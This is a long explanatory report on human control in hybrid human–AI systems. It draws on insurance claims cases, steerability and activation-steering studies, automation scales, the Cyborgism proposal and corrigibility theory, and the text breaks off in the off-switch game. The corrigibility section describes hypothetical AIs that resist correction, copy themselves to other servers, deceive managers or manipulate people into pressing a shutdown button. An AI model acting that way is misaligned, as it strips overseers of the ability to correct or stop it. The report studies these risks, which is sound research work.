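# Human control inside hybrid human–AI systems

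## What control means in a system made of people and AI

A hybrid human–AI system is a group of people and AI components that together produce decisions or actions that neither would produce alone. Examples include a scientist working through a problem with a language model and a company that leaves part of its purchasing to AI programs. Researchers who study control in such systems draw on cybernetics, management theory, philosophy and computer science. They ask what people need to keep setting and changing the goals once machines do much of the work.

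An insurance office is a simple case. An AI reads each claim and recommends a decision, which a reviewer approves or overrules. Managers set targets for claims closed per day and money paid out per quarter, and may also limit how often a reviewer can overrule the AI.

Allianz built an office much like this, called Project Nemo, to handle the many small claims that follow a storm. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, a trade case study, describes a chain of AI agents, each a program that handles one stage of the job. One works out the settlement from the policy's terms, limits and deductibles, and another summarizes what every agent decided and why. The chain finishes in under five minutes, then a claims professional reads the summary and makes the final decision on payment. In *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Allianz says payout decisions are "never automated".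 This is a choice rather than a technical necessity, since Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims went through fully automatic processing in 2025.

### Three questions about one office

Someone who asks whether people control the office could be asking whether the AI changes when told to, whether the reviewer still exercises judgement, or whether anyone can change what the office as a whole pursues. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

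Adjustability is the degree to which people can change what an AI does, by instruction, training, permissions or shutdown. For example, the managers might notice that the AI rejects too many claims for spoiled food and have the engineers correct it. If its recommendations are different the next morning, the AI has some adjustability.

A dispute in American health insurance shows how a company's targets can constrain a reviewer's judgement. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, ran an algorithm that predicted how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. The companies called it a guide. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the health news outlet STAT found that NaviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not keep close to its predictions risked dismissal. Ross and Herman, the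 STAT reporters, describe records in which a medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days for a patient, who received a denial of payment two days later. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the algorithm for coverage decisions, and it told Healthcare Dive that a lawsuit making that charge had no merit. Whatever the truth about individual denials, such a target leaves a reviewer almost no room to disagree, even if the algorithm itself is easy to correct.

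The system-level objective of a hybrid system is the outcome that the system as a whole tends towards. It may differ from the goal of any person or AI in the system, and it is harder to see because nobody need have chosen it. Suppose the office's AI learned from past settlements, its reviewers earn bonuses for closing files, and its managers are responsible for meeting a quarterly payout target. Together these may push the office towards quick refusals that few customers contest. Making the AI more generous might barely change this, since the bonuses and the payout target would remain.

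A component is any part of a hybrid system, human or artificial, whether or not it pursues goals of its own. Informally, an agent is a system that would act differently if it learned that its actions had different consequences (there is also a formal test). This is stricter than the industry's use of the word in "AI agents". The software that scans invoices is a component but not an agent, because it reads them the same way whatever happens as a result. A conscientious reviewer is an agent, because she would change what she signs if she learned that her refusals were ruining people.

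The usual terms for oversight don't capture this, because they describe a person's role, and someone can hold a role without deciding anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three such roles. A human in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In these terms, the reviewer is in the loop and the managers are over it.

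It is also unclear where the office ends, and whether it includes the firm that trained the model. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty with xenobots, tiny robots built from living cells, in *Cognition spaces*, because the experimenters, AI design tools and robotic platforms all belong to the causal system around them. The boundary between the human's and the AI's share of the work also moves. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a "shifting line of control" across which people and chatbots redistribute initiative as they talk.

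### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on "loss of control" to AI for never defining what people stand to lose. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

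Each condition rules something out. Nobody can plausibly aim to travel faster than light. Winning the lottery honestly is possible but not reliable. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine how plausible and reliable it has to be. This is sensible, since a Moon landing was implausible for most of history, but it means people can disagree about whether something is under control. For example, an insurer that settles 95% of its claims on time may think it has control over settlement times, while customers whose claims are late may not think so.

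This definition is unusual because it includes setting goals. Control engineers manipulate an input to make an output behave as desired, and management textbooks describe control as ensuring that staff carry out intended strategies. Both take the goals as given. Research on human–AI co-creation often uses separate terms, as in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), which uses "agency" for the intention and "control" for the operational means of carrying it out. If control covers both, an office that meets every target but can no longer choose its targets has lost control. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies a similar test to students who use generative AI, based on whether they keep control of the process that produces the knowledge, however good the output.

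A more radical objection is that control of social systems is a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that outsiders can only perturb such a system, which then reacts by its own logic. These critics recommend observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what a company does when it steers staff with constraints and incentives, which they would call imperfect control. The reply seems right, if only because we need some word for the difference between an office its managers can redirect and one they can't.

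### Who sets the goals, and at what level

The definition involves two roles. The entity sets a goal, and the system is whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a firm, a loose research community, or an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. It does not have to be conscious. A system can be as small as a thermostat or as large as the Apollo programme, which needed up to 400,000 workers at its height. The roles can overlap. The government that decided to put a man on the Moon was also part of the system that put him there. In the claims office, the insurer is the entity and the office is its system, but the reviewer who is part of that system is also an entity, with her own aims for her cases and her career.

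Goals form a hierarchy. Operational goals, such as verifying an invoice, are at the bottom and are procedural and quick to check. Tactical goals, such as clearing the storm backlog within a fortnight, sit above them. Strategic goals, such as remaining an insurer that people trust, are long-term and often stated so loosely that nobody can say for years whether they were mistaken. Chin and colleagues place ideals above all of these, because ideals give the reasons for the other goals. An insurer's ideal might be that a family who lose their roof should not also lose their savings.

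The level of a goal depends on perspective. Hiring a reviewer is operational for the insurer but may be strategic for the person who takes the job. The level also changes with circumstances. Finding food is normally a routine errand, but in a crisis it becomes a strategic goal.

### Four requirements

An entity in control must be able to set and reset goals. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport. He saves the holiday if he changes his route or books a later flight, but loses it if he refuses to leave the planned road and misses the plane. An insurer that insists on inspecting every house within two days, when a flood has closed the roads, makes the same mistake, because it pursues an operational goal at the expense of the strategic goal above it.

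Pursuing goals then requires a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each stage can fail while the others work. A truck driver may be unable to see the road because the sun is in his eyes, may see an obstacle but be too drunk to decide to avoid it, or may decide correctly and find that the brakes have failed. According to Emerj, the reviewer in Project Nemo works from a summary written by an AI agent, so an omission in that summary would enter the loop before any human made a decision.

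The system also needs requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues count only the responses a system will use, not every response it is capable of. A heating system configured never to run at full power will fail in a blizzard just as a weak one would. NaviHealth's staff seem to have been in a similar position. They had the medical knowledge to depart from a prediction, but a target discouraged them from using it.

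If parts of a system have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals above them and with each other. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one contributes to the other, misaligned if pursuing one endangers the other, and irrelevant to each other if neither happens. A delivery driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant to the company's goals. If the company pays him a bonus for each barcode he scans at the right address, his goal of earning bonuses can be misaligned with its goal of delivering parcels, because he can scan a parcel and keep it. Goals at the same level can also be misaligned, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output.

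These requirements can conflict. Rules that keep a reviewer aligned with the company also remove responses she may need for an unusual case, so more alignment usually means less variety. The 1% target is close to the extreme, since it leaves her hardly any room to deviate from the company's wishes and hardly any capacity to notice that a particular patient is not ready to go home. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", that an institution may have to give up some control over details to keep control of what it wants from them.

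### Lost at one level, kept at another

Because goals are layered and several entities are involved, "the office is under control" is incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and at what level. Chin and colleagues express part of this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which equals "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control generally if it only ever takes up pairs for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control of a particular goal *g* if some available system *s* gives *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An entity can be in control of *g* without being in control of another goal *h*, or the reverse, even when *h* is a sub-goal of *g*.

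A driver can lose control of his truck on a wet road while the delivery company, which sends a replacement, keeps control of its deliveries. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers at once, the company loses control too. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, the loss was uneven. Many passengers died, while some survivors lost their belongings and arrived late but still reached America.

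Who has control matters as much. A driver who steals his load is in control, because he has set a goal and achieved it, but the company is not. In the claims office, a strict target may give managers more control over costs by taking judgement away from the reviewer. A customer who cannot find anyone able to reconsider a refusal has lost control of something that neither the managers nor the reviewer is measuring.

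All parties can lose control together, so it is not a fixed quantity that only passes between them. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which three companies accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. A failure at one of them could disable many offices on the same day and benefit no one.

### How hybrids differ

A spreadsheet-like claims tool and a chatbot that someone talks to all day raise different problems of control. Solé and colleagues classify human–AI hybrids along three axes: the cognitive complexity of the AI, how much feedback control the human has over the interaction, and the depth of exchange, meaning how rich and persistent the information flow between human and AI is.

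| Class | AI complexity | Human–AI exchange | Human feedback control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Low | Low | High | Expert systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner |
| Co-operative | High | Moderate or low | Has to be kept up actively | Language models as collaborators |
| Integrated, regulated | High | High | Strong | Closely coupled pairs in which the person can still monitor and restrain the whole |
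| Integrated, dysregulated | High | High | Weak | An isolated user attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees |

Solé and colleagues divide integrated hybrids, in which perception and decision-making are spread across the person and the machine, by whether the person can still correct the interaction. When the person can, tight coupling helps because corrections travel fast. When that ability weakens, the same coupling amplifies errors and delusions. They add that a breakdown in the person's ability to stabilise the exchange is enough to cause this, even if the person doesn't lack intelligence.

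The scheme is a rough measure. Its axes have no units, and the diagram's caption names human cognitive complexity as an axis where the text has human feedback control. An old claims office with rule-based software is plainly instrumental, and Project Nemo looks co-operative, but none of the classes describes a reviewer under a 1% target, who has little exchange with the AI and little feedback control over it. The scheme also concentrates on human–AI pairs, while the cause of the reviewer's situation lies outside the pair, with whoever set the target.

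### Control of the AI, or of what people care about

Most definitions of "loss of control" that Chin and colleagues collect concern the AI itself. They describe an AI that human oversight fails to constrain, that operates outside human control, or that actively undermines that control. In their summary, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) treats the central problem as ensuring that highly capable machines act in accordance with human intentions. The case for this emphasis is that if people cannot correct a sufficiently powerful AI, they may also lose control of farms, courts and hospitals, and setting bonuses carefully in a claims office would not help.

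Chin and colleagues start with what people want to keep: a reliable food supply, friendships, decent services. They argue that people can lose control of these through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control, as when easily made fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Such disruption does not require anything close to superintelligence. They also think humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, and they note that writers often assume that losing control of AI leads to losing control of everything else without explaining how. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) had already described one such path, in which incentives gradually pull economies, cultures and states away from human preferences. Nyholm (2022) questioned whether control over AI is always good, given that control over others, unlike self-control, can be a form of slavery.

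The wide definition covers drunk drivers and the *Challenger* explosion as readily as anything to do with AI. Because it fits nearly every failed plan, it is little help in ranking the dangers. The hierarchy of goals partly fixes this by singling out losses that reach the highest goals or that nobody can reverse. By that standard, an AI that people cannot correct is plainly serious, and Chin and colleagues count it among the ways to lose the ability to reset goals.

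Both camps have reason to want an adjustable AI, but they disagree about how much more is needed once people have one. Suppose the AI in the claims office follows every instruction and policyholders still receive unjust refusals. Someone who thinks control over the AI is what matters most will look for the fault in the instructions or the training. Someone who starts from what the policyholders need will also ask who set the targets and whether anyone at the office can still change them.

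## Adjusting what the AI does and how much it decides

If managers at a claims office find that their AI rejects too many claims for spoiled food, they can rewrite its instructions or pay for further training. Engineers with access to the model's internals may alter its computations while it runs. The managers can also leave the model as it is and require a reviewer to approve every rejection, or they can switch it off.

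Different people and companies hold these means of control. A reviewer who types requests into the system has much less power over it than the company that deploys it, which usually has less than the developer that trained the model. The table describes the common arrangement, in which a company rents a model over the internet. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, holds nearly all of these means.

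| Means | Who usually holds it | How quickly it acts | What it changes | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a conversation | User | Next reply | One conversation | Changes in qualities the user did not mention |
| System prompt | Deploying company | Next conversation | Every conversation in one product | The same changes, for all users at once |
| Further training | Developer, or a company with access to the parameters or a training service | Hours to months | The model's parameters | Poorer answers to unrelated requests |
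| Changes to internal activations | Whoever runs the model and can reach its internals | Next word | The computation at chosen layers | Shifts in many other behaviours, clumsier text |
| Permissions and approval points | Deploying company sets them, users give the approvals | Next action | What the AI can do without a person | Delay and extra work for reviewers |
| Shutdown | Whoever runs the software | Seconds, or longer if many copies are running | Whether the AI acts at all | Unfinished work that people must take over |

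A system prompt is text that the deploying company places ahead of every conversation. The insurer could add a line telling the AI to accept a power cut as evidence of spoilage, and delete the line the same afternoon if it worked badly.

Further training takes longer because someone has to collect examples, run the training and test the result. Engineers can update all of a model's parameters or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every answer, a correction for spoiled food may also change how it handles storm damage.

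Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Engineers run the model on prompts that express some behaviour, such as concision, and on prompts that suppress it. The difference between the two sets of average activations gives a direction, *v*. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as replacing the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + *αnv*, where *n* corrects for differences of scale between layers and *α* is the strength, which engineers can adjust.

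Permissions and approval points act on the AI's surroundings. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate component that handles approvals for all of a company's AI agents. Its operators specify when a person must step in, who that person is, what kind of response they must give and where they receive the request. For example, any refusal above €5,000 might go to a senior adjuster, who approves or rejects it in a messaging app. Managers could lower the threshold in one place, without editing each agent, but the AI would still recommend the same refusals.

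Cheng and Cheng also suggest that the record of approvals can guide later changes. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company may be able to automate them safely, while frequent overrides may mean that the AI needs tighter limits. This assumes that people check each action before approving it, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" because she has forty files left leaves the same record as one who checked. Separate evidence covers how people use approval points in practice.

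Shutdown is the crudest form of control. It can stop a run of wrongly refused claims in seconds, but the storm claims keep arriving, and an insurer that has dismissed most of its handlers can't leave the AI off for long. A developer can also withhold a model from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Theorists of corrigibility study whether a capable AI would let people stop it.

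### How accurately people can steer a model

A model may be able to write the letter a claims handler wants and still not give it to her. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) separate two reasons a user may get less than she hoped. Suppose the best conceivable letter is worth 10 to the handler, the best one the model can produce is worth 9, and the one she gets is worth 5. The producibility gap is 10 − 9 = 1, and the steerability gap is 9 − 5 = 4.

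To isolate the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues asked people to make a model reproduce outputs it had already produced. In the language-model study, 62 participants worked towards 118 headlines with five models from 2024. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version of it, and had five attempts to prompt the model to turn the first into the second. Separate raters were very satisfied with the results 17% of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the target, so the task was harder than ordinary work, where a handler can type the sentence she wants.

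In a larger study of image models, Vafa and colleagues used 554 target images to test whether people learn to steer. In 62% of cases, participants' fifth image was closer to the target than their first. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewriting produced 52% as much improvement as people did. Much of people's improvement may therefore have come from trying several times rather than from steering.

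A high steerability score isn't enough by itself. A model that could produce only one letter would score perfectly, because everyone who aimed for that letter would get it. It would also lack requisite variety, since it would have the same response to every claim.

Vafa and colleagues measure how close people get to a target, but they don't distinguish doing too little from changing the wrong thing. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by scoring texts from 0 to 1 on four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length). Each text is therefore a point in a four-dimensional space, and asking for a rewrite means asking to move the text from its current point to a target point.

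Steering error is the distance between the target and where the rewritten text ends up. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality is the sideways movement divided by the whole distance moved. Suppose a user asks for an increase of 0.4 in reading difficulty and no change in formality, and the model raises both by 0.3. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.71.

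Chang and colleagues tested language models on 2,048 requests, pairing each of 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses with 32 goals. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Its median orthogonality, a measure of unrequested changes, was 0.718, the best of any model that had only one attempt. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but they were hardly better at avoiding unrequested changes.

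When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B to make text harder to read and didn't mention formality, the model usually made the text more formal too. It was less accurate when asked for unusual combinations, with a steering error of 0.535 for requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 for requests to move them together. This matters in a claims office, where a refusal letter should be both formal and easy to read.

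The orthogonality score exaggerates the problem somewhat. Each request in the main test changed three of the four attributes, so the score also counts changes in the wrong proportions, which a reader may not mind. The attribute values come from formulas, such as one that estimates reading difficulty from word and sentence length.

More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but did little to reduce side effects. Sampling several answers and keeping the best one worked better. With four samples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a lower steering error than GPT-4.1 with one (0.404 against 0.429). Each further doubling of the number of samples reduced the median error by 0.031 at most, so further improvement soon requires a lot of computation.

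Reinforcement learning also helped in a simpler test with two attributes and a request to change one of them. The small Llama's average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, the measure of side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. One reason is that the untrained model had copied the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. When Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463 because the model became worse at making the change the user wanted.

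Intervening more deeply in the model does not solve the problem either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making a model express a given concept in its answers, using two small open-weight models from Google's Gemma 2 family. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how clearly the concept appeared, whether the answer still addressed the question, and how fluent it was. The figures below show changes from the smaller model's normal behaviour on English prompts.

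| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Training all parameters (13 concepts; the other rows use 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, activation steering with a trained direction | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean, activation steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

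A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, but its relevance fell by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.11 for prompting. The larger drop could mean that more answers were off topic, or that the same number were further off topic.

Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, general knowledge and social bias. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than prompting on either model without also having worse side effects. Steering's advantage is that its strength can be adjusted, which allows stronger effects than a prompt can achieve.

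Ong and colleagues measured these side effects in more detail. They steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested were linked, so steering one behaviour typically shifted another 22 to 33. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so an engineer who steers the claims office's AI towards concision should expect it to explain refusals in less detail.

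Some links between traits reverse depending on which trait is steered. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. In 68–78% of cases, Ong and colleagues could predict whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease without steering the model. These predictions are useful for deciding what to check, but many are still wrong.

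None of these four studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well follow instructions more closely. But Chang and colleagues found that newer and larger models had improved mainly in how far they moved, which is some reason for caution. A manager who corrects the spoiled-food problem and then checks only spoiled-food claims would miss most of what these studies measured.

### Dividing decisions between people and AI

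People can also adjust how much the AI decides. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale that engineers still use. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

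A system can automate different functions to different levels. Parasuraman and colleagues list four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Allianz's Project Nemo automates most of the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice to a claims professional. If Nemo paid claims automatically unless the professional objected within ten minutes, the choice would move to level 6, even with the same model and reviewer.

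The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure whether people or the AI direct the process. Cheng and Cheng use it only for systems in which the AI drives the process and calls on people selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which people decide and the AI assists. They expect companies to move from AI in the loop to human in the loop as AI agents become able to act.

Adjustable autonomy means changing the division of decisions while the system is running. In the related tradition of mixed-initiative systems, either the person or the AI can take the next step. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) describes such systems by who decides how to proceed and who is responsible for the decision. It treats people and AI as equal participants by default, which works well for describing a single exchange. But an office also has to settle who may change the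 division of decisions, and people and AI are not equal in that choice.

The division of decisions between human and AI can change without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a human decision is worth 10, an AI decision is worth 7, and each minute of delay subtracts 1. If the AI asks the reviewer and she takes *w* minutes, the result is worth 10 − *w*, so asking is better only if the expected wait is under three minutes. If each minute subtracts 10 instead, the limit falls to 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. A reviewer who needs a minute to read the file will then no longer be asked, although the AI is as obedient as before and her judgement is still better.

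Asking the human is worthwhile when *w* < (*H* − *A*)/*c*, where *w* is the wait in minutes, *H* and *A* are the values of the human and AI decisions, and *c* is the value lost per minute of delay. A better AI shortens the acceptable wait, as a faster environment does. If the human's decision is worth 10 and each minute of delay loses 1, improving the AI's decision from 7 to 9 lowers the limit from three minutes to one.

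Handing decisions back and forth can keep the reviewer involved for longer. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the decision's value by 1, and she answers after one minute half the time but is otherwise away for an hour. Her expected wait is 30.5 minutes, so under the simple rule, the AI would never ask. But it could ask, wait one minute and then decide alone if she hasn't answered. The decision would then be worth 9 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 7.5, compared with 7 if the AI never asks.

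The office can also give the reviewer more time by making delay less harmful. Suppose a family has nowhere to sleep, and each minute of delay does 10 units of harm. The AI books a hotel room, which costs the equivalent of 1 unit and reduces the harm to 0.1 units a minute. Waiting for the reviewer is now worthwhile if she answers within 20 minutes. Booking the room increases her control over the claim more than any improvement in the AI's obedience would.

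These sums depend on accurate estimates of the values. The AI might average 7 and still make a few disastrous refusals, which are the cases where a person is most useful. The formula also omits the value of maintaining reviewers' skills and of meeting customers' wishes for a human decision. If the insurer cares about these, it has to include them in *H* or require some decisions to wait for a person regardless of the delay.

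### When the AI can change the objective

So far the AI has taken decisions within goals that people set. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider AI that can change the controller itself, including its goals. By "agency" they mean the authority to make such changes while the system is running, which is different from the test for an agent that this report uses elsewhere. They write the AI's action as

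*u* = *π*<sub>*α*</sub>(*I*; *θ*, *ζ*),

where *I* is the available information, *α* selects a strategy, *θ* stands for the strategy's parameters and *ζ* describes the goal. A further variable, *c*, describes how the parts of the system connect. The five levels differ in which of these the AI can change.

A level 1 system cannot change its parameters, memory, strategies, tools, workflow or objectives, so a claims program at this level applies the same rules every day. At level 2, the system can adapt its parameters and build a memory, for instance by adjusting its estimate of repair costs as invoices arrive. At level 3, it can choose between strategies or tools supplied by its designers, such as a quick estimate and a full damage model. At level 4, it can rearrange the workflow, perhaps by adding a fraud check between the estimate and the payment. At level 5, it can rewrite its objectives,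 for instance by replacing "settle valid claims within a week" with "keep payouts below last quarter's", and then design a workflow to match.

Eslami and Yu distinguish this authority from autonomy, which is the ability to act without outside help under a fixed policy. The older scale, from Parasuraman and colleagues, leaves this authority out. A payment program that runs without human input but never changes its rules is at level 10 on the older scale and level 1 on Eslami and Yu's. An AI that waits for approval of every payment but rewrites the payout target overnight is at level 5 on both. The reviewer who approves those payments may still have no influence over the office's goals.

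The higher levels are also harder to keep stable. Engineers have standard ways to show that a system stays stable if it adapts slowly or waits long enough between switches of strategy. Eslami and Yu argue that these guarantees can fail when adaptation, switching and delay interact. A claims AI, for example, might tighten its fraud rules every week while appeals against wrongful refusals take a month to arrive. It could tighten the rules four times before the first evidence of a mistake, then loosen them too far when the appeals come in. Eslami and Yu's mathematics concerns physical systems such as vehicles, so the claims example is only an analogy.

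Even at level 5, their model limits the AI to a set of allowed goals and designs that people fix before deployment. Setting these limits may be the most important adjustment people can still make. An insurer could forbid any objective that directly rewards refusals. It would then need someone with the authority to revise the limits when the AI finds an objective that follows the rule but has the same effect.

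### Cyborgism and the finest adjustment

*Cyborgism* (2023), a post on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, proposes the opposite arrangement, in which the AI has no goals and a person guides it from one passage to the next. The aim is to speed up research on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) without building autonomous agents. The method uses base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. The post calls them simulators because they can continue a document in almost any voice without steering it toward a particular outcome. According to the post, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant narrows its range and makes it more goal-directed.

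The main tool is Loom, an interface that displays possible continuations of a text as a tree. The user generates several, keeps one, and can branch again from any point. Janus, who built Loom and wrote an appendix to the post, reports generating from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations at a time and usually branching again within a paragraph. Janus steers mostly by selecting and typing fragments, and seldom writes whole passages. According to the post, the human is in control because "the human is the only one steering", and not merely because she is the most powerful part of the system.

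Other research gives some support to steering by selection. Chang and colleagues' best-of-four result shows that a model's samples often include a good answer even when the first sample isn't one. Vafa and colleagues let people choose between suggested images instead of rewriting prompts. When the suggestions were tuned with reinforcement learning, the final image beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for prompting. Neither study tested Loom or base language models, and the evidence for cyborgism is mostly anecdotal, by the post's own account. Janus found GPT-3 useful for understanding language models but not much direct help with alignment research.

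Commenters on the post doubted that the human would be the only one steering. One pointed out that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Another expected failures to look more like new goals that neither the person nor the model had before than like a power struggle. A third, who was otherwise enthusiastic, said the claim that only the human steers is false without qualification, because the model also shapes the text between the human's choices.

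The third objection seems right, even for a model without goals. A person who chooses one of eight continuations supplies at most three bits of information, and the model supplies the rest of the paragraph. Janus also noticed this limit, and could control any feature of the text but only so many at once. Chang and colleagues measured a drift towards formality, though in models with further training. This drift shows that a model can pull text in a consistent direction without pursuing a goal.

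One commenter described losing the barrier between personal thoughts and generated text, and warned about lost sleep and spirals of negative thinking. Janus replied that seeing many continuations side by side had helped because it made each one look arbitrary. But Janus agreed that the practice carried psychological risks.

Others thought cyborgs would be too slow, citing Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a model takes over a share *p* of the work, the process can become at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is twice as fast for half the work and ten times as fast for 90%. A person who chooses every paragraph keeps *p* low, and one commenter expected agents to outcompete such a person. Another replied that people should still build tools to keep humans involved for as long as possible.

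The post anticipated a similar pressure, comparing an AI tool to a missile that becomes more accurate if its designers let it steer itself. It also warns that people will be tempted to record the human's choices and automate them. A Loom session produces the data needed to do this, as does a log of approvals in Cheng and Cheng's design.

Developers have since done what the post argued against. In 2023 it could describe language models as poor at pursuing goals, staying coherent over long tasks and staying in touch with reality, and it urged researchers not to fix these weaknesses. Companies now sell models that plan, use tools and carry out long tasks, and Cheng and Cheng assume that such agents will make most routine decisions. The post's premise therefore no longer holds for most users, because the AI in their system does some of the steering. This doesn't refute the narrower proposal,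 since people can still run a base model in a tool like Loom, but they would lose much of what makes current models useful and have to wait for a person at every branch. A researcher exploring an idea might accept that, but an insurer with ten thousand storm claims and a cost of delay like the one above almost certainly would not.

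## Why an obedient AI does not by itself keep people in control

People can adjust an AI only as long as it doesn't stop them. Simple claims-processing software can't prevent the managers from switching it off, but a more capable AI with a goal of its own might first copy itself to another server or persuade the managers that nothing was wrong. Theorists have therefore looked for ways to build an AI that doesn't resist correction. In their models, an AI that never resists can still do more harm than good, depending on the people who are supposed to stop it.

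### What makes an AI corrigible

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they set four minimum requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other programs.

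An AI that maximises some measure of success has a reason to fail all four. Suppose the claims office built an AI to maximise the number of claims it closes, and the managers now want it to settle claims fairly instead. Fewer claims would close after the change, so the AI's current measure gives it a reason to prevent the change. It could reach this conclusion without an instinct for survival, and even while knowing that its programmers had meant something else.

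Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose it expects 10 units of value from carrying on. If obeying the shutdown button is worth 2, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If obeying is worth 50, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception, because an AI with a reason to mislead people would look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. They want an AI that never has an incentive to mislead people.

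### Why an uncertain AI might leave its switch alone

One way to remove the incentive is to make the AI unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that aims only to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The AI is considering an action worth *U*<sub>*a*</sub> to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off.

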